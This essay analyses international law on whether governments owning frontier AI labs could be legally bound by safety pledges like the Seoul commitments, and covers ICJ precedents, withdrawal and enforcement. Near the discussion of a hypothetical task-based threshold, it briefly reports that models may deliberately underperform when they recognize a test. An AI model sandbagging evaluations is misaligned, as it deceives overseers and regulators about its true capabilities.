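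A new statement could change this. If the President said after the takeover, "The accord I signed applies to our laboratory, and the United States will honour it," he would be making a promise about the state's own conduct. A court could then read the two texts together, as the ICJ did with the French statements of 1974. The Joint Commitment would provide the details of the four layers, and the new statement would show that the United States had promised to apply them.

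The signature would also carry more weight if the takeover came first. If a president signed the same document while the government owned one of the companies, others could fairly argue that "our companies" included that one. But if the company still had its own chief executive and that person signed too, the simplest reading would be that the executive had committed the company and the president had endorsed the arrangement. The case that the president had committed the state would be stronger if the government had dissolved the company and moved the laboratory into a ministry. There would then be no company to make the promise, so a signature on the laboratory's behalf would have to be the state's.

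Government ownership of the laboratory would do less to prove an intention to be bound. A president who calls a document "morally binding" says the same thing about its legal status whoever owns the laboratory. But ownership would probably change how other governments behaved. They would have good reason to ask Washington for assurances about a laboratory it ran, even if they might not ask about a private company's auditors.

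The reply to such a request could matter more than the original signature. Suppose Japan asked whether the four layers still applied, and the US Secretary of State replied in a diplomatic note, "The United States undertakes to maintain all four at the laboratory." As the country's foreign minister, the Secretary needs no special authority to make that commitment. The note would have most of what the Joint Commitment lacks, because it would commit the state itself in reply to another government.

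The two governments might still disagree about what the United States had promised. A laboratory inside a ministry has no board of directors, so it could not set up the independent board committee that the fourth layer requires. An auditor whom the government chose and paid might not be independent of the laboratory's owner. Even if the laboratory satisfied all four layers, it could still train and deploy a model above the Seoul thresholds, because the Joint Commitment requires companies to monitor their models and fix problems but sets no level of risk at which they must stop.

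## Whether the pledge is clear enough to bind

The Seoul pledge, unlike the Joint Commitment, includes a promise to stop. But even if a government re-issued the pledge as its own and its president signed it, another state seeking to enforce that promise would still have to establish the fourth premise, that the terms are clear and specific. Some of the pledge's terms are, but they mostly concern publishing documents. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much less definite than it sounds.

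### What Principle 7 requires

Under Principle 7 of the Guiding Principles, a declaration creates obligations for a state "only if it is stated in clear and specific terms". If the scope of the obligations is in doubt, the interpreter must choose the narrower reading. The interpreter gives most weight to the text, together with its context and circumstances.

A vague promise may create no obligation, as with the Rwandan justice minister's speech. A promise can also be clear in some cases and doubtful in others. If a state promised to release no "large" AI models for two years, people would disagree about which models were large, but the promise would at least cover those that are large on any definition.

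The International Law Commission put the text first because it "best reflects its author's intentions". It reached this view by analogy with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but the analogy has limits. In a 1998 fisheries case between Spain and Canada, the ICJ held that treaty rules apply to a state's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction only as far as they suit a unilateral act. Focusing on the text is also slightly awkward for a re-issued pledge, because a court would be inferring a state's intentions from words that companies agreed to.

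Clear terms don't have to be precise. The ICJ held Azerbaijan to a promise to "do all in its power", though Azerbaijan had made that promise to the court itself. A more serious problem arises if the state that made a promise can also decide what it means.

### The promise to stop

In paragraph IV of the text announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations, such as filters that block requests for weapon designs, cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is the only sentence in the eight numbered paragraphs that uses "commit" as a verb. A state could comply with it simply by not acting. If a president made the same statement, it would sound firmer than anything France said in 1974.

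The problems appear when another government tries to prove a breach. Suppose the state's laboratory releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The complaining government must show that the model has crossed a threshold, but under paragraph II the state sets the thresholds itself. It may define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The state could therefore choose a threshold of "a 5% chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack within ten years". Two competent experts might calculate very different figures for that chance, and the state would have most of the data.

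The state also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has to assess the risks before deployment, but before and during training it only has to do so "as appropriate". A state that finished a training run without testing the model could say it had not considered earlier tests appropriate. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is therefore weaker than the promise not to deploy one.

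Even if the complaining government proved that a model had crossed a threshold, it would still have to show that the state's filters and security measures were inadequate. The thresholds mark risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and signatories may continue if they themselves "assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The state could also rely on the condition that mitigations "cannot be applied". Read narrowly, those words cover only a model that no mitigation could make safe enough, not one whose mitigations the state has failed to put in place.

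OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how much of this depends on the developer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks under the company's own safety framework. It remained unsure for more than three weeks. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

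If a state had made the Seoul promise and deployed such a model during those weeks, the uncertainty would have helped the state, because the complaining government would have had to prove that the model had crossed the threshold. A finding like the one on 1 September would only have moved the dispute to the safeguards. A better promise would put the burden of proof on the developer, for example by ruling out deployment until tests show that a model is below the threshold.

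Paragraph IV still places some limits on a state. The binding force of a declaration rests on good faith, and a state could hardly claim good faith if its own testers reported an intolerable risk with no available remedy and it deployed the model the next day. The pledge's closing definitions also help a little, since they include "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A court might decide that a state with untestable thresholds had not set any. But these arguments cover only careless or brazen governments, and a government that chose its experts with care could usually deploy a model without being found in breach.

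France's 1974 promise avoided this difficulty because any atmospheric explosion would breach it, however little fallout it caused. Under paragraph IV, whether there is a breach depends on the size of the risk, so a state could deploy a model and call the risk negligible, as France had called its fallout.

A pledge can be clear enough to satisfy Principle 7 even if breaches would be hard to detect. A promise never to train another AI model would be clear, even if the state could break it in a secret data centre. Other governments would lack proof, but they would know what counted as a breach. Paragraph IV is less clear, because governments with full access to the laboratory might still disagree about whether the state had complied.

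### The other clauses

The rest of the pledge is a mixture. The table lists what each part would amount to if a state had issued it.

| Part of the pledge | What the state would be promising | What another government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | To publish a safety framework by the summit in France | Whether the framework exists and when it appeared |
| Opening | To explain changes of approach publicly, with reasons | Whether an explanation followed each change |
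| Opening | To follow "current best practices", such as red-teaming | Very little |
| I | To assess risks before deployment | Whether an assessment took place, if the state publishes it |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk | Whether thresholds exist, but not whether they are low enough |
| III | To describe how it will keep risks below them | Whether a description exists, but not whether the measures work |
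| V | To "continually invest" in managing risk | Little, unless spending stops altogether |
| VI | To assign roles and "sufficient resources" | Whether people hold the roles, but not whether resources suffice |
| VII | To publish how it is keeping the promises, with exceptions | Whether it publishes anything |
| VIII | To explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | Whether an explanation exists |

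The promise to publish a framework is specific and has a deadline, and outsiders have been able to check whether signatories kept it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, including ten of the sixteen original signatories. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Their absence from the list does not prove that they published nothing.

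The pledge's deadline was the French summit, which took place in February 2025. A government that re-issued the pledge word for word in 2027 would be promising something its lab had either already done or could no longer do on time, so it would need to set a new date.

The signatories named no body to decide what "best practices" are. On a narrow reading, "current" refers to practice in May 2024, so a state could comply by using methods that everyone else had since abandoned. Some items on the list are more concrete. For example, users can tell whether a product marks its images as AI-generated. Other items require very little. A state could satisfy the promise "to work toward information sharing" with one meeting.

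The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the numbered paragraphs, and each time the signatory decides what is appropriate. The pledge uses "will" for setting out thresholds, but only "should" for explaining how the signatories chose them and for giving examples of intolerable situations. Those details would have helped another government most in arguing that a model had exceeded a threshold.

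Paragraph VIII is clear and nearly empty. A state whose laboratory consults nobody could comply by publishing the sentence "No external actors are involved."

The promises about documents are still useful. If a government had bound itself to publish thresholds and did not, other states could quickly prove the breach. If it did publish them, other states could measure its models against them, which would make the promise in paragraph IV easier to enforce.

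### Promises to the home government

The clauses that give the home government a role lose their purpose when that government takes over the lab. If it made these promises in its own name, it would be promising to consider its own test results, take its own advice and share secrets with itself, and other states would gain nothing. A foreign safety institute might count as one of the other testing bodies mentioned in paragraph I, or as a "trusted actor" under paragraph VII, but the state would decide whether it counted. To keep the outside check that the companies had accepted, a government would have to replace "home governments" with something like "the safety institutes of at least two other states".

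### The companies' own frameworks

A government might prefer to adopt its lab's own safety framework, which is longer than the Seoul pledge and sets the thresholds the pledge left open. But the added detail has not always made these frameworks more definite.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, would have been a good candidate for a binding pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out steps the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but adds that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

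The pledge's most definite sentence is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A foreign government could check whether the reports appeared on time, but a state that owned Anthropic could keep that promise while telling other countries very little. Anthropic may redact a report to comply with national security restrictions, and the state would write those restrictions. Outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version of any heavily redacted report that covers a "highly capable" model, unless the law forbids it.

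Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise ends when the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress. Measuring the doubling requires a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. The company acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold of the same kind took judgements "more subjective than we would like". A court could hardly find the terms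 clear when the company that wrote them has had such difficulty applying them.

The terms of OpenAI's framework are harder to establish because the company is replacing it. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The framework's central test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. OpenAI claimed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had made this test more demanding.

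*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, comes closest to a rule among OpenAI's later statements. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This would be a serviceable promise if OpenAI had instead written that it "will not continue" such a run without the documentation, because the sentence identifies both the document and the event it must precede. But the company described full safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, as an "aspirational north star", and it was still writing the framework that would codify the practice. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it uses sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A state that repeated such an explanation would be describing what its laboratory does,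 and would have to add a promise to keep doing it.

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, lists version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) as the latest on its *Frontier safety* page. The framework's most definite sentence commits the company to a "critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. This specifies both what Google must do and when. But a footnote lets Google skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers. It is also unclear whether a state laboratory that gave a model to its own country's armed forces would be deploying it externally.

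The consequences of the assessment are less definite. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed parts of the update but found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Even the people making these judgements can find them hard. According to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out, in the October 2026 summary of its assessment, that its Gemini 4 Argon model had reached various thresholds.

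All three companies' commitments also depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its lead over rivals. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google considers which capabilities are already available in other companies' models, since its own release may then add little risk. Companies have sensible commercial reasons for such conditions, and Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. But because of these conditions, a foreign government trying to enforce a promise would have to prove facts about laboratories in third countries before it could show what the state had promised.

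### Text A: an endorsement

Imagine a country, Arcadia, that has bought all the shares in a leading AI company but left it as a company. The prime minister tells reporters:

> "The government welcomes the laboratory's safety framework and is confident that the laboratory will continue to follow it."

Arcadia is very unlikely to be bound by the statement. The prime minister can bind the state by virtue of the office, but almost every other factor weighs against a binding commitment. "Welcomes" expresses approval, and "is confident" predicts what someone else will do. The statement is meant for the press rather than for any other state, and its only terms are those of the company's own framework.

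Another state could answer that the prediction is about Arcadia's own conduct, because a sole shareholder decides whether the laboratory follows its framework. The French President's remark that a round of tests "would be the last" was also a prediction about something he controlled, and the ICJ treated it as a promise. This is a fair point, and it would be stronger if Arcadia had just ordered the company to keep the framework. But France was talking about tests it carried out itself, and two states were suing it over them at the time. The other state would also gain little by winning, because it would have a right to see the laboratory follow a document full of conditions, perhaps including a statement that the company cannot commit itself unilaterally.

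### Text B: a promise to keep to the Seoul pledge

Now suppose that Arcadia has dissolved the company. Its technology minister tells an international AI summit:

> "The laboratory is now part of my ministry, and it will keep to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul."

The laboratory is now clearly the state's, since a ministry's acts are the state's. The minister runs it and represents Arcadia in talks on AI, so the minister plausibly has authority to bind Arcadia, though this is not certain. "Will keep to" is a promise about future conduct and goes further than the expressions of willingness that failed to bind Chile. But the minister is adopting commitments labelled voluntary in their own text, and no other government has asked for an assurance. The audience includes many governments and the minister addresses none in particular, which calls for extra caution before treating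 the statement as binding.

The statement has the same terms as the Seoul pledge, including its gaps. A court would probably treat it as a political commitment. If the court found that Arcadia intended to be bound, it could hold Arcadia to publishing thresholds and explaining changes, but it would have trouble finding a duty to withhold a particular model.

The best argument against this result relies on a case that leaves nothing to interpret. Suppose the ministry publishes a report finding that its new model exceeds the threshold for biological weapons and that no mitigation can reduce the risk, then deploys the model a week later. Arcadia set the threshold itself, and its own findings on the risk and the mitigations both go against it. Under Principle 7, a court must read a doubtful obligation narrowly, but even the narrowest reading of paragraph IV covers this deployment.

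That argument would probably show that the terms are clear enough. It is weaker evidence that Arcadia intended to create a legal duty, and the word "voluntary" would still count against that intent. Later statements could help establish it, as in the French case. If Arcadia published definite thresholds and its foreign minister then told other governments that they could rely on the minister's promise, text B might become part of a binding commitment.

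### Text C: a promise by the state

The last text comes from Arcadia's president, who sends it to every other government:

> "Arcadia undertakes towards all other states not to deploy any AI model that completes more than 20 of the 100 tasks in the annex, and to stop training any model that does. It will test every model in training once a month by the method in the annex, including models for its armed forces. This declaration creates legal obligations for Arcadia, which will register it with the United Nations."

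In this example, the tasks are to find and exploit flaws in well-protected software without human help. The annex sets the tools, time and computing power that a model may use. The monthly test is necessary because nobody can test a model before it exists. If the pledge were only a promise not to train models above the threshold, Arcadia would have to guess at the start of each run whether the model would exceed it.

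Arcadia is probably bound, because its president has the authority to bind it and the text states that intention outright. Registration would be further evidence of the intention, as it was for Egypt's declaration on the Suez Canal. A declaration to the whole world calls for caution, but the president has said that Arcadia owes the duty to all other states. A model that completes 21 tasks is above the threshold, however dangerous Arcadia thinks it is. The mention of the armed forces also closes the gap that the governments at Seoul left for secret models.

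Arcadia's lawyers might point out that Arcadia could have signed a treaty, as the ICJ said of Mali in 1986. That argument would be weak against a text that expressly creates legal obligations. A better one would be that Arcadia runs the test itself, so the promise depends on Arcadia's own measurements as much as paragraph IV does, and the number 20 only makes the promise look exact.

A recent proposal from OpenAI gives this argument some support. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the company's call for the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Such a limit may be less suited to a legal promise than a single number suggests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that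 laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom also reported that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. If Arcadia had promised to stay within a certain perplexity, measured by its own secret method, its lawyers would have a good case that the promise was too unclear to bind it.

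The objection fails against Text C because the annex sets out the test method. Another state could run the same 100 tasks on any model that Arcadia sold abroad. It could not test a secret military model, but the promise would still be clear even though the state lacked evidence. Arcadia could remove most of the remaining doubt by letting foreign inspectors repeat the test.

The promise is narrow, however. It does not cover a model that helps design a virus but is poor at breaking into computers, though the Seoul pledge would at least have required Arcadia to consider that risk. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on models that deliberately underperform, and thezvi noted that Argon was much more aware of being evaluated than its predecessor. A model that completed only 19 tasks because it recognized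 the test might be just as dangerous as one that completed 50, but on a restrictive reading Arcadia could deploy it without breaking its promise.

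## Taking the promise back, and who could complain

Suppose that two years after Arcadia makes the promise in text C, its laboratory has a model that completes 60 of the 100 tasks, and the armed forces want to use it. The president tells other governments that Arcadia is withdrawing the declaration. Whether Arcadia may deploy the model now depends on the fifth premise, that the state has not validly withdrawn its promise.

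### The rule against arbitrary withdrawal

Principle 10's rule against arbitrary revocation comes from the 1974 judgments, but the International Law Commission had "no doubt" that states may withdraw or amend their declarations in certain circumstances. The rule also covers amendments, so Arcadia could not avoid it by keeping the declaration and raising the limit from 20 tasks to 90.

The principle's three factors (the declaration's own terms, other states' reliance and changed circumstances) are not a complete list, so a court could also consider others, such as how much warning the state gave. The Commission cited no judgment on whether a state had validly withdrawn a declaration like Arcadia's. A court would have to borrow heavily from treaty law.

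### What the text allows

Text C has no clause on withdrawal. Arcadia could argue that it was therefore free to withdraw at any time, but the ICJ rejected a similar implied freedom in France's case.

The declarations by which states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction offer some guidance because they are also unilateral, although the Guiding Principles do not cover them. The American declaration of 1946 required six months' notice of termination. On 6 April 1984, according to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, the United States modified it, intending to exclude disputes with Central American states immediately. Nicaragua sued three days later, and the ICJ held the United States to the six months' notice. The Court added that good faith requires reasonable notice to withdraw even a declaration with no fixed duration.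 By the same reasoning, Arcadia would at least have to warn other states well before it deployed the model.

A state that had re-issued the Seoul pledge would have more freedom to change its position. The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced has no withdrawal clause either, but it provides that the companies' "approaches" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future". The companies must then explain any change, and their reasons for it, in public updates.

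Companies have changed their safety pledges, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its earlier promise to pause. Its reasons were partly scientific and partly competitive, whereas the signatories at Seoul had cited only "the evolving state of the science" to justify their freedom to change.

If a government re-issued the pledge word for word, it would keep the freedom to change its approaches, because the clause allowing this would be part of its own promise. It is harder to say whether that freedom extends to the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model. The government could argue that it does, because the clause covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" and the promise to stop is in paragraph IV. A state complaining of a breach could reply that the approaches may change but the outcomes may not, and that the first outcome is that the signatory manages its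 risks effectively. A government that deployed a model it considered intolerably dangerous would not be managing its risks effectively.

The complaining state has the better reading, but the rule of restrictive interpretation favours the government. A court would probably let the government replace its tests and thresholds, and might let it replace the promise to stop if it gave a reason based on new science. The government would find it harder to justify abandoning that promise simply because a rival was ahead. Abandoning it in secret would break the one clear condition in the clause, that the signatory explain itself publicly. But that condition has no deadline, so the explanation could come after the deployment.

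A government could also re-issue the promises without the clause, and could then withdraw them only as far as Principle 10 allows. If it instead reserved a right to change anything at any time, the limits on withdrawal would matter little, because a court would doubt that it had meant to be bound at all.

### What counts as reliance

In its commentary on reliance, the Commission must have meant that withdrawal is more likely to be arbitrary if other states have changed their position because of the promise and would suffer from its loss. But the passage is oddly drafted, and read literally it lists reliance by other states among the situations in which a state may withdraw.

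Suppose a rival country, Ruritania, was training a similar model when Arcadia made its declaration. Ruritania's government cancelled an order for chips, halted the project and told its parliament that Arcadia's promise had made the project unnecessary. When Arcadia withdraws, Ruritania is two years behind. This is about as clear a case of reliance as there could be. If Ruritania had stopped because it could not get enough electricity, or had felt safer without changing what it did, it would have little evidence of reliance to show a court.

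Such losses might also support a claim of estoppel. Under Principle 10, they count against Arcadia's attempt to withdraw its promise, though Ruritania does not need them to establish that Arcadia was bound. Arcadia could reduce the harm by giving Ruritania enough notice to restart its project before Arcadia deployed anything. A withdrawal that took effect overnight would be much harder to defend.

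If nobody had relied on the promise, Arcadia could withdraw it more easily but would still need a reason, because reliance is only one of the factors. Some states may also struggle to prove that they relied on it. A government that had slowed a secret military programme because of the promise would have to reveal the programme to a court to prove this, and might choose not to.

### Whether a rival's advance is enough

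Arcadia's most likely excuse is that circumstances have changed. Another country has deployed a model that completes 80 of the tasks, and Arcadia's generals say that holding back is now too dangerous.

The International Law Commission allowed withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only within the "strict limits" of Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach.

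The argument seldom succeeds, as the two judgments that the Commission cited show. In 1961 Iceland agreed that the ICJ could hear disputes with Britain and West Germany if Iceland extended its fishing limits again. When it did so a decade later, it refused to take part in the lawsuits and argued, among other things, that fishing methods had changed. The Court held in 1973 that a change could release a state from its promise only if it made performance essentially different from what the state had originally undertaken. New fishing methods might have been a reason for wider limits, but they had not transformed Iceland's promise to let the Court settle the dispute.

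The second judgment, from 1997, concerned a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and later tried to terminate the treaty, citing the end of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new knowledge about environmental damage. The ICJ did not think that these changes, even together, radically transformed the obligations. It also found that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses that allowed the parties to take account of it.

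Arcadia would have trouble meeting this standard. Competition between AI developers was obvious when its president made the declaration, so a rival's advance was foreseeable. The promise has also become harder to keep, but Arcadia's duty not to deploy the model is essentially the same. The election of new leaders would be an even weaker reason, since the collapse of a whole political system did not release Hungary.

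Arcadia could answer that it promised restraint to keep such models out of use, and that its restraint serves no purpose once another country is using one. This is a serious argument, especially if the rival has used its model to attack Arcadia's power stations. But other rules, such as those on self-defence and necessity, might cover an emergency without ending the promise for good. And if the absence of rival models was essential to Arcadia's consent, its president could have made the promise conditional on that.

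If a government re-issued the Seoul pledge, this argument would be even harder to make about changes in the science. The pledge's clause on evolving approaches shows that the signatories expected the science to change, much as the parties to the Danube treaty had. A government could use the clause to update its methods, but it could not easily claim that scientific progress was unforeseen.

New science could still be a good reason to amend text C. If researchers showed that the 100 tasks no longer measured anything dangerous, Arcadia could publish the findings, consult other states and replace the tasks with an equally strict test, and few people would call the change arbitrary.

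### Which states could complain

If Arcadia's withdrawal is invalid, deploying the model is a breach. The Articles on State Responsibility distinguish between states injured by a breach and other states that may also object.

Under Article 42, a state is injured if the duty was owed to it individually. If Arcadia had made its promise in a diplomatic note to Japan alone, no other state could complain. If the duty was owed to a group of states or to the international community as a whole, a state is normally injured only if the breach specially affects it. A country whose hospitals lost their computer systems in an attack by Arcadia's model would qualify. A state is also injured if the breach radically changes the position of all the other states in performing the same duty, as may happen when one party breaks a disarmament treaty.

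Article 48 gives narrower rights to states that are not injured. They may complain if the duty protects a collective interest of a group they belong to, or if it is owed to the international community as a whole. They can demand that the responsible state end the breach and promise not to repeat it, but they can claim reparation only for the benefit of the victims.

Text C, in which Arcadia "undertakes towards all other states", leaves it unclear which article would apply to most countries. Arcadia may have made a separate promise to each state, so that a breach injures all of them, or it may have taken on a single duty to the international community. In *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) described the French statements as made *erga omnes*, or towards everyone, but it said that "interested States" could insist on such promises, without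 defining the term. In 2022 the ICJ let The Gambia sue Myanmar for alleged breaches of the Genocide Convention, although The Gambia had suffered no special injury. But both countries were parties to that treaty, so the judgment does not settle who can enforce a unilateral promise.

Other states could hold Arcadia to its promise without having to hold back their own models. Under Principle 9, a unilateral declaration creates no obligation for another state unless that state has clearly accepted it. Ruritania could welcome the declaration, slow its own project in reliance on it, and still speed up again whenever it liked. To bind its rivals too, a government would need a treaty, or at least their clear acceptance of a matching duty.

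### Bringing a case to the ICJ

A state with a good claim may have no court that can hear it, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both sides consent. They can consent for a single case, in a treaty, or in a general declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction over legal disputes with other states that have made one. In *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, Karsu (2026) counted 75 states with such declarations after Iceland filed one in February.

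The July 2024 edition of the United Nations list shows the following for five states that either matter most to AI or hosted the Seoul summit.

| State | Acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction |
|---|---|
| United States | None: it gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its acceptance |
| China | None: in 1972 the People's Republic disowned a 1946 declaration by the previous government |
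| United Kingdom | Yes, with exceptions, under a declaration of February 2017 |
| France | None: it gave notice in January 1974 that it was ending its acceptance |
| South Korea | None: it does not appear on the list |

Of the six countries whose companies first signed the Seoul pledge, including the United Arab Emirates, only Canada accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

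In 2026 Vanuatu tried to sue France over two uninhabited islands in the South Pacific. According to Reuters' *Vanuatu Tries to Raise Island Dispute with France to Top UN Court*, the Court forwarded the claim to France and said it would do nothing more "unless and until France consents". A country that complained about a French state laboratory would receive the same answer, unless a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction or France had accepted its jurisdiction in the pledge itself.

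Britain's acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction has limits that could block a claim about a British laboratory. The Court's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) reproduces the declaration of acceptance, which excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, so Canada, India and Australia could not use it to sue. Other states must give six months' written notice of a claim, while the United Kingdom may add new exceptions with immediate effect. If Japan gave notice of a claim about a British AI model, the British government could exclude disputes about AI before Japan was allowed to sue.

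Canada has had a similar combination since August 2023. Penny's *Compulsory in Name Only* (2026) describes the change as Canada's effective withdrawal from compulsory jurisdiction.

France, the United States and the United Kingdom all ended or narrowed their acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction after another state had sued them over a matter of national security. France did so during the nuclear tests cases, and the United States during Nicaragua's case. The United Kingdom did so after the Marshall Islands sued it, India and Pakistan, accusing them of failing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. The ICJ rejected all three applications, finding that the Marshall Islands had not made its disagreement with each country clear enough before suing, so there was no dispute to decide (Amann 2017, *Obligations Concerning Negotiations Relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*).

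The British government then excluded most disputes about nuclear weapons anyway. The Court can now hear such a dispute only if the other four recognized nuclear powers have also consented and are taking part. BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* quotes the minister, Alan Duncan, who linked the new declaration to the Marshall Islands case. Inside Story quotes his explanation that British conduct could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation". A government that owned an AI laboratory and feared its rivals would have an obvious reason to make the same argument about its models.

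### New Zealand's return to the Court in 1995

France's 1974 promise is the only one discussed here whose beneficiary returned to the ICJ to ask whether the state was still keeping it. In June 1995 President Chirac announced eight further nuclear tests in the South Pacific, to begin in September. New Zealand could not base a new case on France's general consent to the court's jurisdiction, because France had ended that consent. It relied instead on the 1974 judgment, which allowed it to return to the court if the basis of the judgment changed.

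On 21 August 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to resume the case it had begun in 1973. The Court's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995) sets out New Zealand's argument. New Zealand said that its original complaint covered contamination from nuclear tests of any kind, and that the Court had treated a promise about atmospheric tests as sufficient in 1974 because France was then holding no other tests in the Pacific. It said evidence now suggested that underground explosions could contaminate the sea as well. It also argued that France had to assess the environmental effects before testing.

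France replied that the old case was closed and had concerned only atmospheric tests. It also argued that the Court could not even enter the request in its list of cases without French consent. France carried out the first explosion on 5 September, six days before the Court opened two days of hearings.

New Zealand lost by twelve votes to three. The Court accepted that in 1974 it had not ruled out a special procedure for returning to the case, separate from the ordinary ways of starting a new one. But New Zealand could use that procedure only if the basis of the judgment, France's undertaking to hold no more atmospheric tests, had changed. France had held none, so the Court did not consider the evidence about underground tests or the newer environmental law. It also dismissed requests by Australia and four Pacific island states to join the case.

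The Court again quoted the 1974 statement by New Zealand's prime minister, which counted against New Zealand because it had asked only for an end to testing "of this kind". A government that asks for a promise about AI should therefore describe the danger broadly. If Arcadia had promised only not to release a dangerous model, and then used one inside its laboratory to design weapons, it could argue, as France did, that it had given up one activity and remained free to carry on another.

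The 1995 order suggests that withdrawing consent may not fully protect a state. If France had resumed atmospheric tests, New Zealand could have met the condition for reopening the case, even though France had long since stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction. That route depended on the earlier lawsuit, and a state that receives an AI pledge outside court has no such case to reopen.

### What the promise changes without a court

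Even if no court can hear the case, a binding promise gives other states a legal complaint. They can send a formal protest, demand that Arcadia stop using the model and ask it to justify its withdrawal under Principle 10. If the promise were only political, Arcadia could answer that it had changed its policy. A prompt protest also helps show that a dispute exists, which the Marshall Islands failed to do. It makes it harder, too, for Arcadia to claim later that other states accepted the withdrawal.

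An injured state could also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations to the other state. Suppose a treaty requires Ruritania to supply Arcadia with chipmaking machines. Ruritania could suspend deliveries until Arcadia stopped using the model. It would first have to call on Arcadia to comply and, except in urgent cases, offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and it may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

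Without a binding promise, Ruritania could still respond with unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as cancelling a state visit, but it would have no right to suspend the treaty on this ground. The Articles on State Responsibility leave open whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures on behalf of others.

The promise may matter inside Arcadia's government too. A foreign ministry lawyer can object that deployment would be unlawful as well as unwise, and officials who oppose deployment can insist that the government give notice and explain itself. It is uncertain how much this would achieve. France held no atmospheric tests after 1974, but it had already planned to move its testing underground, so its record does not show that the legal duty restrained it.

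All of these responses require some knowledge of what Arcadia has done. In 1973 and 1974 New Zealand could analyse samples of fallout on its own territory, and it told the International Court of Justice that the samples proved France had continued testing. An AI model used only by Arcadia's armed forces leaves no such samples. Satellite images, electricity use and purchases of chips might reveal a large training run, but not how many of the 100 tasks the model could complete. A former employee might supply the test results, but other governments would need to establish that they were genuine.

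International judges can make some allowance for this. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Albania controlled the waters in which mines had damaged British warships, so the ICJ let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, though the inference still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Ruritania might meet that standard if Arcadia's model broke into its networks and left traces that experts could identify. The standard would be much harder to meet if the model had never left a military data centre. If Ruritania suspended the chip treaty on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong, it would be the state in breach.
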